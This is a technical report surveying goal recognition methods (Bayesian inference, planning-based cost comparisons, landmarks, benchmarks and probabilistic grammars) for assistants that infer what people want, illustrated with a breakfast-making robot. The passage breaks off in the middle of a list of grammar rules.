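# Goal recognition over very large goal spaces for assistants that infer what people want

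## What goal recognition is and what an assistant needs from it

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve by observing what it does. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. In *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021) define the task as one in which the observer starts with a set of hypotheses about the goal, a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations. Researchers have built recognisers for software help systems, physics tutoring programs, story understanding and robots in the home.

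The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) describes a robot helping a woman named Alice make breakfast. She will drink either coffee, which takes a mug and ground beans, or juice, which takes a glass and pressed oranges. She will eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. If the oranges, cream cheese and milk are all in the refrigerator, the robot cannot tell which breakfast she wants when she opens it, because all four combinations need something from inside. If she then takes down a mug, juice becomes unlikely, but the bagel and the cereal remain as likely as before, so the robot would be guessing if it poured the milk.

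This report separates several terms that everyday speech often blurs. An *action* is a single step, such as taking down the mug. A *plan* is a series of actions, and a *goal* is the condition the agent wants the plan to bring about, such as having coffee in the mug and cream cheese on the bagel. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, so it can express degrees of preference (Alice would rather wait five minutes than drink weak coffee), whereas a goal only divides outcomes into achieved and not achieved. A *value* is a more lasting concern, such as health or thrift, that leads a person to adopt some goals and drop others. Alice might choose cereal because it is healthy or because it is cheap, so a robot that gets her breakfast right still doesn't know which value led her to choose it.

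Mirsky and colleagues distinguish three tasks that researchers have at various times called plan recognition. Activity recognition labels stretches of noisy sensor data, such as video of a football match. Goal recognition works from discrete symbols, each of which may be evidence for several conflicting hypotheses. Plan recognition returns a structure that shows which tasks the agent has done and which are still to come, usually with the goal at the top. Researchers still use the names inconsistently. Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey of the field's assumptions, that Ramírez and Geffner (2009) infer goals in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, despite the title. An assistant often needs some of both goal and plan recognition. For example, the robot may be able to infer that Alice wants coffee but not whether she means to grind the beans herself.

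Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson named the problem in 1978, describing it as an intersection of psychology and artificial intelligence. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen gave it the formal treatment that framed later discussion, in which the observer has a library of known plans and looks for the smallest set of top-level activities that accounts for everything observed. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates this with a library of four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If someone gets a gun, the observer concludes that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person also goes to a bank, the observer concludes robbery, because one robbery is a simpler explanation than a hunting trip plus a cheque. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, which first appeared in 1999,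 criticise this method for ignoring how likely each plan was to begin with. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman had fixed this in 1993 by treating recognition as Bayesian inference, under which two common errands can be a more probable explanation than one rare crime. Most recognisers still depended on hand-written plan libraries, and Ramírez and Geffner set out to change that in 2009.

### The formal problem

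Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, state the definition now in common use. A goal recognition problem is a tuple ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩, where:

- Ξ is the domain model, which describes the available actions and their effects;
- I is the initial state;
- 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ} is the candidate set, the finite list of goals to which the recogniser can give any probability;
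- O is the ordered sequence of observed actions.

The observations may have gaps. If Alice's whole plan has ten actions and the robot sees four of them, the observation percentage is 40, and the six missing actions may fall anywhere in the sequence. The recogniser returns a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each.

The definition also requires the true goal to be in 𝒢. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) says that the formalism "bakes into the definition" the presence of a goal that explains the observations. Kautz had earlier needed explicit "closed world" assumptions that the library contains every reason anyone could have for an action, and remarked that Bayesian methods implicitly make a corresponding assumption when they treat the hypotheses as disjoint and exhaustive. With the library of four activities, this means assuming that nobody gets a gun for target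 practice, and in the kitchen example, that nobody takes down a mug to put flowers in it.

### Bayes' rule over goals

To turn observations into probabilities, most recognisers use Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) · P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) · P(G′)

P(G) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(O | G) is the *likelihood*, the probability of these observations if the agent had that goal. P(G | O) is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the observations. The denominator sums over every goal G′ in the candidate set and only rescales the posteriors so that they add up to one.

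Suppose the four breakfasts have equal priors of 0.25, and Alice takes down a mug with probability 0.9 when she wants coffee and 0.1 when she wants juice. When the robot sees her take down a mug, each coffee breakfast scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and each juice breakfast scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. After rescaling, each coffee breakfast has a posterior of 0.45 and each juice breakfast 0.05. The robot can be fairly confident about the drink but has no evidence about the food. If Alice instead has juice nine mornings out of ten, seeing the mug makes coffee and juice equally likely, and all four breakfasts have a posterior of 0.25.

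Many papers set priors equal for simplicity, even though priors matter this much. Masters and Vered found that these papers often leave it unclear whether a method supports unequal priors, or whether it should update them after each new observation. An assistant that has spent months with one person has information it can use to set more accurate priors. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) derives priors from the agent's preferences.

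A recogniser that assigns probabilities to goals can also tolerate an occasional action that doesn't fit. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of an agent making soup who picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going back to the cooking. A recogniser that accepts only goals that explain every action would reject soup because of the plate. A Bayesian one can give the odd action a low but non-zero likelihood and still rank soup among the most likely goals.

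The likelihood is the hard part because it requires a model of how somebody with a given goal would behave. One approach, *inverse planning*, evaluates each goal by how well planning towards it explains the observed actions. It reverses planning in that it "infers a goal from a plan" (*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, 2023).

### Plans, costs and imperfect choices

The usual model of planning is the one that artificial intelligence researchers call classical. It describes the world by a set F of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment, and a state is simply the set of facts that are true. An action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*), which must hold before the agent can take it, a list Add(*a*) of facts that it makes true and a list Del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. Taking the action in state *s* produces the new state

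s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a).

Grinding coffee might have the preconditions "beans in grinder" and "grinder plugged in", add the fact "ground coffee ready" and delete "beans in grinder". A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and any other fact may be true or false. Each action has a cost of zero or more, the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest cost. The classical setting also assumes that the effects of every action are certain and that both agent and observer know the initial state completely, which is often not the case in a real kitchen.

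If people always followed optimal plans, the likelihood of any detour would be zero, and one wasted step could eliminate the true goal. *Boltzmann rationality* is a softer assumption. It says that an agent chooses cheaper actions more often:

P(a) = exp(−β · c(a)) / Σ exp(−β · c(a′))

Here c(*a*) is the cost of the best plan that begins with *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost option. Suppose Alice can start her coffee in two ways, with total costs of 4 and 6. With β = 1 she picks the lower-cost way with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.88, and the other with probability about 0.12. With β = 0 each has probability 0.5. With β = 3 she picks the lower-cost way more than 99 times in 100. The probabilities depend only on the difference in cost, so costs of 104 and 106 give exactly the same probabilities as 4 and 6. This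 is questionable as a description of people, because a two-minute detour matters less to them on a long trip.

β also decides how confident the recogniser is. Imagine two equally likely goals, and an action that costs 4 under one goal and 6 under the other, with the alternative action costing the reverse. Seeing that action gives the better-fitting goal a posterior of about 0.73 if β is 0.5, 0.88 if β is 1 and 0.998 if β is 3. The ranking is the same in each case. A recogniser with the wrong β can therefore name the right goal every time and still misstate badly how sure anyone should be. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, built a Boltzmann likelihood from the costs that an ordinary planner computes.

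### Whether the person is acting for an audience

How somebody behaves also depends on whether they want the observer to understand. Goldman and colleagues trace the distinction between *keyhole* and *intended* recognition to Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of being watched or does not care. In intended recognition, the agent acts so that the observer will understand. Later work adds an adversarial case, in which the agent tries to hide the goal or suggest a false one. The agent being observed can also be a robot. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström have a robot choose the plan that best helps an observer distinguish its goal from the alternatives.

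The distinction changes how a recogniser should interpret an action. If Alice starts by putting the cereal box on the counter just so the robot will see it, she has taken an extra step to communicate. A keyhole recogniser would treat that step as a small inefficiency, but an intended recogniser should treat it as her most informative action. She can also speak, though speech does not always make her goal clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) includes household problems in which the person's goal stays ambiguous even after the assistant has watched the actions and heard the instructions.

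Keyhole recognition is nevertheless the default in the literature. Masters and Vered identify 20 assumptions that researchers in model-based goal recognition frequently make, often without stating them. The defaults include a single, unchanging goal and a model of the world and its action costs that the person and observer share. Someone who lives with an assistant is likely to violate all of these assumptions. For example, people change their minds halfway through breakfast, and a shelf that a robot can reach easily may be too high for Alice.

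Goldman and colleagues raise a further complication, which is that an assistant acts as well as watches. Ordinarily, a missing step is evidence. If Alice takes down a mug and has still not ground any beans ten minutes later, she is less likely to want coffee. But if the robot ground the beans for her, it learns nothing about what she wants from the fact that she did not. An assistant has to keep its own actions separate from hers when it updates its probabilities, which earlier theories of plan recognition had no proper way to do.

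### Goals built from parts

Alice's four breakfasts come from two choices with two options each. A *combinatorial goal space* is a set of goals built from parts in this way, so its size grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose a household is described by 20 yes/no facts, such as whether the dishwasher is running, the table is set or the window is open. A goal may require each fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it unspecified, which makes 3²⁰ possible goals, or about 3.5 billion. Some of these are impossible in practice and one has no requirements, but each additional fact triples the total, and a real home has far more than 20 facts.

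Research benchmarks have far fewer candidate goals than an assistant faces. The test problems that Ramírez and Geffner used in 2010 had between 2 and 20 on average, depending on the domain, and those that Gusmão and colleagues used in 2026 have between 2 and about 20. These small numbers suit inverse planning, which compares the observed actions with a plan for each candidate goal. *NOPA* (2023), which introduces a home assistant that infers goals as it works, notes that inverse planning can be slow when the goal space is large.

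*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from these sizes. It trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where a goal is a complete design on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The paper counts more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of the same kind.

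That kind of work concerns the *assistance game*, a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDP", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, chance first draws an initial state and a set of reward parameters θ, which encode the goal. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step *t* the person takes an action aᴴ, the assistant takes an action aᴿ, both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the environment moves to a new state. Both players want to maximise the expected value of

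Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The assistant can base its choices only on the history of states and actions so far.

The possible values of θ serve as the candidate set, so an assistance game contains a goal recognition problem. The assistant is rewarded for acting well on its beliefs, not for naming the goal, and the belief it needs depends on the action it is considering. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.45 to coffee and a bagel and 0.45 to coffee and cereal, it has a strong reason to grind the beans but a weak one to pour the milk. The assistant therefore needs the probabilities of the goals as well as their order.

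### Three tests for a recogniser

An assistant's needs suggest three tests for any goal recognition method. One is whether the method can handle a very large number of goals. A recogniser that must examine every candidate goal may be excellent on a benchmark with 20 goals but unusable in a home with billions of possible goals.

An assistant also needs a recogniser whose confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the recogniser is right. When the recogniser gives a goal a probability of 0.8, for example, that goal should be the true one about 80 per cent of the time. The field's standard score does not measure this. Gusmão and colleagues follow the usual rule and count a recogniser as correct when the true goal is among those tied for the highest probability. A recogniser that gives the true goal 0.26 and three rivals 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 therefore gets the same mark as one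 that gives the true goal 0.99, although the two situations are very different for a robot deciding what to do with the carton of milk in its hand.

The remaining test is how the method behaves when the true goal is not among the candidates. Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one, however badly they all fit. If Alice wants the mug for flowers, the probabilities of the four breakfasts still add up to one. A method does well on this test if its confidence drops or it signals that none of the candidates explains what the person is doing. The usual benchmarks cannot test this because they include the true goal among the candidates.

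## How a planner can be used to recognise goals

A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a description of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner showed how to use one to recognise goals. For each candidate goal, the planner works out how efficiently the goal can be reached by a plan that includes all the observed actions. If those actions would be a detour on the way to a goal, that goal is a poor explanation of them.

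The method does not need the plan library that Kautz and most later researchers relied on. To build a library for Alice's kitchen, somebody has to write down every way of making coffee, including fetching the mug and the beans in either order. A planner generates these variants from descriptions of the actions. It also handles combined goals, as when someone who wants both coffee and a bagel mixes the steps of the two tasks. Ramírez and Geffner note in their 2010 paper that with a library, it is unclear when separate plans for two goals form a plan for both.

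### Keeping the goals that an optimal plan explains

The 2009 rule keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order the observer saw them. Other actions may come in between. For example, a plan with the steps a, b, c, d, e, a is compatible with seeing b, d and then a, but not b, d and then c, because c comes before d in the plan.

Planners take goals as input but not observations, so Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into extra goals. For each observed action they add a marker, a new fact that becomes true only when the agent takes that action after all the earlier observed ones. Suppose the robot has seen Alice take down a mug and later open the refrigerator. The refrigerator marker becomes true only if she opens the refrigerator when the mug marker is already true. Any plan that makes her breakfast and makes both markers true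 must therefore contain both actions in the right order. The planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal alone and the lowest cost of reaching it together with all the markers. The method keeps the goal only if the two costs are equal, because then the observed actions fit into an optimal plan for it.

In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a pile and the agent wants to build a tower that spells *year*, *yeast* or *tray*. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T from the table. The shortest plan for each word has 14 steps. Only *tray* has a 14-step plan that includes all three observed actions, so the observer rules out the other two words.

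Finding optimal plans is slow. The exact method took at least 20 minutes for each problem of this kind with about 20 candidate words. Ramírez and Geffner also tried a rough estimate of plan costs that involves no search. It took about a third of a second, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74 to 94 per cent, depending on how much of the plan the recogniser was given.

A more serious problem is that the rule fails as soon as the agent wastes a step. The 2010 paper shows an agent crossing a grid towards one of six possible destinations. The agent gets there, but its route doesn't match a shortest path to any of the six, so the 2009 rule rejects them all, including the right one. In the same way, if Alice opens the wrong cupboard before she finds the mugs, the robot has to reject all four breakfasts. The robot could in principle take an empty answer as a sign that the true goal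 is missing from its list, but it would also get an empty answer whenever Alice forgot where she keeps things.

### Turning costs into probabilities

The 2010 version replaces the yes-or-no test with a comparison between two costs. Write c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that complies with the observations, and c(G, ¬O) for the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not comply. The difference is

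Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

Ramírez and Geffner then use the Boltzmann rule as though the agent had only two options, complying and not complying:

P(O | G) = k · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(¬O | G) = k · exp(−β · c(G, ¬O))

These two probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant k and leaves a likelihood that depends only on the difference:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

An unmodified planner can compute both costs. Each marker needs the one before it, so the last marker is true exactly when a plan complies with the whole sequence. For each candidate goal G, the planner searches for the lowest-cost plan that reaches G with the last marker true, then for the lowest-cost plan that reaches G with it false. Twenty candidate goals therefore take 40 calls to the planner.

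In this example, three goals have equal priors and β = 1. For goal A, avoiding the observed actions would add 2 to the plan's cost, so Δ = −2. For goal B, avoiding them would not change the cost, so Δ = 0. For goal C, the observed actions are a detour that adds 4 to the cost, so Δ = 4.

| Goal | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

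The likelihoods add up to about 1.40, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. No goal's probability falls to zero, so one wasted step no longer rules out the true goal. In the grid example, three destinations on one side are the most probable at first. The probabilities shift as the agent turns, and by the eleventh step they settle on the correct destination.

The ranking is sensible, but the numbers are hard to trust as probabilities. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, and a goal with Δ = 0 has a likelihood of 0.5 whatever β is. With equal priors, observations therefore cannot make a goal more than twice as probable as a rival with Δ = 0. If 19 rivals have Δ = 0, the leading goal's posterior is at most 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), just under 0.1.

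This happens because the formula uses only the cheapest plan on each side, not the number of plans. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four equally cheap plans, only one of which complies. An agent choosing among them at random would comply one time in four, but the formula gives a probability of one in two. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), give a more extreme example, a map with two shortest routes to one destination and 3,003 to another. The agent is on a shortest route to both. Its position is much better evidence for the destination with two routes, yet the formula gives both destinations the same probability.

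The 2010 experiments could not have exposed this weakness, because they measured only how often the true goal ranked at the top and how many goals tied with it. The results depended heavily on the planner. With an optimal planner, the true goal was always at the top or tied for it in the block-word problems, but each problem took 20 to 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took only 53 seconds, but it never put the true goal at the top when the recogniser saw 10 per cent of the actions, and did so in only 73 per cent of problems when the recogniser saw them all. Δ is a small difference between two larger numbers, so its sign can flip if the plan behind one of them is a few steps too long.

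### Cheaper ways to compare costs

An assistant has to update its beliefs while the person is still acting. With 20 goals and ten observations arriving one at a time, the 2010 method solves 400 planning problems. Half of them are awkward because the planner must find the best plan that omits or reorders at least one observed action but may include all the rest.

Masters and Sardina avoid the awkward half. They replace c(G, ¬O) with c(G), the cost of the best plan for the goal with no condition about the observations:

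Δ′ = c(G, O) − c(G).

The second term stays the same as observations come in, so the recogniser calculates it only once per goal, which reduces the 400 problems to 220. In tests on maps from a computer game and on layouts of connected rooms, running time fell proportionally more than the number of problems. When the recogniser had seen the first 80 per cent of a path through the rooms, the older formula took an average of 35 seconds per problem and the new one took 2.5 seconds.

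The two formulas usually give the same result. If some optimal plan does not comply with the observations, then c(G) and c(G, ¬O) are equal, and so are Δ′ and Δ. They differ only when every optimal plan complies. Then Δ is negative and Δ′ is zero, so using Δ′, which takes less computation, amounts to replacing every negative Δ with zero. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) extends the proof from route-finding to planning in general.

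They regard the exception as a corner case, and it never came up in their randomly generated map problems. In the example with three goals, A and B both end up with Δ′ = 0, and the posteriors change from 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01 to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The exception deserves more attention in a home. An open map nearly always has another route of the same length, but many household actions have no substitute. Suppose the only way to make coffee in Alice's kitchen is to use the grinder, and she grinds some beans. No plan for coffee avoids that step, so the 2010 formula gives coffee a likelihood of 1. If grinding beans is a detour of one step for someone who wants juice, and coffee and juice are the only candidates, coffee gets a posterior of 0.79. The faster formula gives it 0.65. Coffee ranks first under both formulas, but a robot that waits for 75 per cent confidence before it boils the water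 would act only under the 2010 formula.

For a person walking through a building, Masters and Sardina simplify the comparison again. The cost of getting from the entrance to the person's current position is the same whatever the destination, so it cancels out when the recogniser compares destinations. The ranking then depends only on where the person came in and where they are now. An airport could work out in advance the most probable boarding gate for someone standing at any given spot. On this model, the ranking is the same whether the person walked straight there or stopped for a newspaper and a coffee.

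*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* avoids full planning. The paper proves that finding the goals with the smallest exact cost difference is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It therefore estimates the difference. Each action gets a variable for the number of times a plan uses it. A standard solver then finds the lowest total cost under conditions that every real plan must meet, once with the observed actions required and once without that requirement. These conditions constrain how often actions occur but not their order, so the solver may return a set of actions that nobody could carry out. The resulting cost is never higher than that of a real plan, but the difference between two such underestimates can be too high or too low.

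The estimates take about 0.6 seconds per problem. When the agent followed an optimal plan, the goals the method returned overlapped with the exact solution by 71 per cent with a tenth of the actions observed and by 91 per cent with all of them. The solver can also ignore a fixed share of the observations in case the sensors are faulty. With spurious actions added and less efficient agents, the average overlap was 69 per cent. The method returns a set of goals without probabilities, so the assistant would need another way to estimate how likely each goal is.

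### Counting landmarks

A *landmark* is a fact or action that every successful plan for a goal must include. If Alice's only coffee is whole beans, grinding them is a landmark for coffee. Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi built a recogniser on this idea that does no planning while it watches. Gusmão and colleagues give its score for a goal as the share of the goal's landmarks that the observer has seen so far:

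score(G, O) = |{l ∈ L(G) : l ∈ O}| / |L(G)|,

where L(G) is the set of landmarks for G. The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie.

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but fast algorithms find many of them. The recogniser can run these algorithms before the person starts to act. After that, the work grows in proportion to |𝒢| × |L(G)| × |O|, the number of goals times the number of landmarks per goal times the number of observations. With 20 goals, 16 landmarks each and 8 observations, that is 2,560 simple comparisons, whereas the 2010 method would make 40 calls to a planner.

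The score is not a probability, and it can favour one goal over another without any evidence for the difference. Suppose coffee with cereal has five landmarks and coffee with a bagel has eight, because Alice slices and toasts her bagels. After she has taken down a mug and ground the beans, cereal scores 2/5 and the bagel 2/8. Neither action is evidence about the food, but the recogniser picks cereal because it has fewer landmarks.

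Gusmão and colleagues used this landmark recogniser as the baseline in their 2026 benchmark study. They tested it on problems from four domains: stacking blocks, working out what a student on a campus is doing, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dockside robots. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. With 10 per cent of the actions observed, the recogniser's answer included the true goal in 45 per cent of problems, while language models scored between 3 and 67 per cent on the same problems. When 30 per cent of the actions were observed, the recogniser's accuracy rose to 59 per cent. It reached 69 per cent when half were observed, 87 per cent when 70 per cent were observed, and 99 per cent when all were observed. The recogniser took a few seconds per problem.

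Accuracy of 45 per cent from a tenth of the actions is far better than guessing. In the block problems, which had 20 candidate goals, a random pick would be right about 5 per cent of the time. But the recogniser returned only 1.3 goals on average at that stage, so it usually gave a single answer, and a robot that acted on those answers would start making the wrong breakfast more than half the time. By the time the answers become reliable, the person may have already made most of the breakfast.

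### Benchmarks built with a single planner

The actions in these benchmarks come from planners, not people. To create a test problem, researchers usually pick a goal, let a planner find a plan for it and delete some of the actions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing datasets all come from planners that search in much the same way. Recognisers are therefore tested on a narrow range of plans, although different agents could reach the same goal in quite different ways.

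A planner that returns several plans for one goal generated five for each goal. In the opening example, the goal is a tower of four blocks. Given half of the actions in each plan, the landmark recogniser identifies the tower from only one of the five plans.

Over the whole dataset, a goal counted as recognised only if the recogniser succeeded on a required share of that goal's five plans. With 10 per cent of the actions observed, 57 per cent of the goals it selected were correct when one success in five was enough, and 13 per cent when it had to succeed on all five. With half of the actions observed, the figures were 90 and 54 per cent, and with all of them observed, 95 and 93 per cent.

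Part of that fall comes from the scoring rule, since succeeding on all five plans is harder than succeeding on one, even if no planner has any habits. A comparison with the old dataset would better separate this effect from planner bias, but it gives weaker evidence of bias. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the recogniser's accuracy on the old data was 85 per cent with a tenth of the actions observed and 95 per cent with half. On the new data it was 76 and 91 per cent if all five plans had to succeed, but 82 and 97 per cent if three out of five were enough, which is close to the old results. These figures are much higher than the 45 per cent in the benchmark study because they also count every wrong goal that the recogniser correctly rejects. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that names one wrong goal and misses the right one is still 90 per cent accurate. The study clearly shows that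 when a recogniser has seen few actions, its success on one plan for a goal is a poor guide to its success on another. How much planner bias raised the older benchmark scores remains uncertain.

### Paths that several goals share

Some early mistakes are unavoidable because different goals can begin with the same actions. If Alice makes her coffee first, she takes the mug, fetches the beans, grinds them, brews the coffee and opens the refrigerator whether she will go on to have a bagel or cereal, since the cream cheese and the milk are both kept there. Both goals explain these five actions equally well, so no method that relies on those actions alone can tell which goal she has.

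In 2014, Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced a measure of this limit, the *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment. Masters and Sardina describe it as the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal plan before an observer can be sure of its goal. To calculate it, Keren and colleagues set up a planning problem in which two agents pursue different goals but get a discount for acting together. The optimal solution keeps the agents together for as long as possible, and their goals become distinguishable when they separate. A year later, Keren and colleagues extended the method to agents that waste a limited amount of effort.

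Changing the environment can improve recognition, because the measure is a property of the environment. If Alice kept her milk in a separate small fridge, the robot would know what she was going to eat as soon as she opened either door, one step sooner than before. Keren and colleagues call this *goal recognition design*. Its use in a home is limited, because people arrange their kitchens for their own convenience. Goals built from parts are especially hard to tell apart early, because any two goals with several parts in common can share many steps.

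### Adding statistics about people

When the actions that goals require cannot distinguish two candidates, other evidence might. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of somebody who drinks two beers in front of the television, gets up, returns to the kitchen and then walks along the hallway to the bathroom. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet. Most people would guess the toilet as soon as the person stood up. The planning-based methods gave the shower and the toilet the same probability until the person was standing next to the toilet. The 28 earlier observations, which included the beer drinking, did not help them decide sooner. These methods compare the costs of plans, and drinking beer adds the same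 cost to every goal because using the toilet does not require it.

Wilken and colleagues therefore combine a planner with a simple statistical model, a *naive Bayes* classifier. The classifier learns from recordings of people how often each fact about the world is true when somebody has a given goal, then multiplies these probabilities as if the facts were independent. The combined system averages the planner's and the classifier's goal probabilities, giving the planner more weight as observations accumulate. In the beer example, the combined system ranked the toilet first after the person's first step, but only by 0.32 to 0.29, and the researchers had set the classifier's probabilities by hand.

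They also tested the system on recordings of people in a kitchen, each making brownies, eggs, a sandwich, a salad or a pizza. They counted an answer as correct only if it ranked the true recipe above all the others, which is stricter than the usual rule and closer to what an assistant needs. The classifier did better during the first 10 to 20 per cent of the actions, and the planner did better after that. The weighted average generally matched the better of the two. Between about 3 and 30 per cent of the way through, it beat both, most clearly when the classifier had learned from only three to seven recordings.

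The planner in that system compared plan costs using a method that was similar to Masters and Sardina's and needed less computation. The 2010 method got worse once it was given more than 20 per cent of the actions. Recordings averaged between 58 and 111 actions, depending on the recipe, and the markers made the planning problems so difficult that the planner often found poor plans or none within its limit of 340 seconds.

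The classifier needs examples of people pursuing each goal, whereas a planner can evaluate any goal on the list, even one that nobody has ever pursued. Using statistics therefore brings back some of the work that planning had removed. An assistant can collect examples for common breakfasts, but not for every combination of tasks somebody might want to do on a particular morning.

### What planning-based recognition still needs

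A planner removes the need for a library of plans, but somebody still has to supply a model of the domain and a list of goals. The model can be large. Wilken and colleagues used one with 3,411 actions and 1,627 facts for an extended version of the kitchen data with ten recipes. The model also has to match the person's situation. If the robot's model places the mugs in the left-hand cupboard, but Alice moved them to the right-hand one yesterday, her walk there will look like a detour for every drink that needs a mug.

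Goals that the person cannot reach cause a different problem. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, note that recognisers based on classical planning discard such goals at the outset, because they have no plan whose cost can be compared. People are less strict, as Zhang and colleagues found when they showed 95 participants puzzles in which a character has to push a box to one of two places, and asked which place the character was aiming for. Before the character had moved, participants chose a reachable place over an unreachable one only 61 per cent of the time, and once they had seen some moves, it made little difference whether a place was reachable. An assistant that discards unreachable goals can miss cases where a person needs help. If Alice has run out of coffee beans, no plan in the kitchen leads to coffee, so the robot rules out coffee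 as her goal and does not help her get it.

Every method here still starts from a given list of candidate goals, as Ramírez and Geffner's did in 2009. Each method scores the candidates one by one, so its running time grows at least in proportion to their number, and it cannot suggest a goal that is not on the list.

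## Plans and goals described by probabilistic grammars

A grammar can generate an unlimited number of sentences from a limited number of rules. Researchers in plan recognition use grammars to describe behaviour in the same way, with actions as the words, plans as the sentences, and the goal at the top of the parse tree. Rules can also combine small goals into larger ones, so a grammar-based recogniser can work without the fixed list of goals that planning-based recognisers need. However, somebody has to write the rules, as with the older plan libraries.

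### Parsing actions as an unfinished sentence

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* has terminal symbols, which stand for actions an observer can see, and nonterminal symbols, which stand for larger tasks. Each rule breaks a task into a sequence of smaller tasks and actions, and has a probability. The probabilities of the rules for each task add up to one. The grammar is context-free because these probabilities don't depend on what else is happening. Some tasks are *roots*, meaning a person can have them as goals in their own right.

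Suppose Alice starts her morning with either coffee or cereal, with priors of 0.75 and 0.25. The robot has these rules, in which capital letters mark tasks:

| Task | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Grounds, brew | 0.8 |
| Coffee | Milk, Grounds, brew | 0.2 |
| Cereal | fetch bowl, Milk, pour | 0.6 |
| Cereal | Milk, fetch bowl, pour | 0.4 |
| Milk | open refrigerator, take carton | 0.9 |
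| Milk | take carton from shelf | 0.1 |
| Grounds | grind beans | 0.5 |
| Grounds | open tin | 0.5 |

Alice opens the refrigerator and takes out the carton. This is only the start of a plan, so the robot needs the total probability of all the plans that begin with these two actions. For coffee, only the rule that starts with Milk fits, and the milk must come from the refrigerator, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of everything she might do next add up to one, so the rest of the plan does not change this figure. For cereal, the same reasoning gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Bayes' rule then gives

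P(Coffee | O) = (0.75 × 0.18) / (0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.36) = 0.135 / 0.225 = 0.6.

Cereal has the remaining 0.4. Her actions fit cereal twice as well, but coffee was three times as likely to begin with. The parse also shows where she is in each plan, so the robot can predict her next action. She will fetch a bowl with probability 0.4, grind beans with probability 0.3 or open the tin with probability 0.3.

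Software for parsing sentences does not work well for recognizing plans. Pynadath and Wellman (2000) point out in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* that the usual parsing algorithms expect a complete sequence. An assistant that misses some of a person's actions will not have one.

### Rules that depend on the situation

Fixed probabilities also describe people poorly, because people choose differently in different situations. A driver already in the left-hand lane, for example, will not move further left. Pynadath and Wellman introduced the *state-dependent grammar*, in which the probability of each rule depends on the current state. The state can include facts the observer sees, such as the positions of cars, and facts about the person's mind that it cannot see. A separate set of probabilities describes how the state changes after each action.

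Their main example is a driver on a one-way road with three lanes. A simplified version has seven rules:

- Drive → Stay, Drive
- Drive → Left, Drive
- Drive → Right, Drive
- Drive → Pass, Drive
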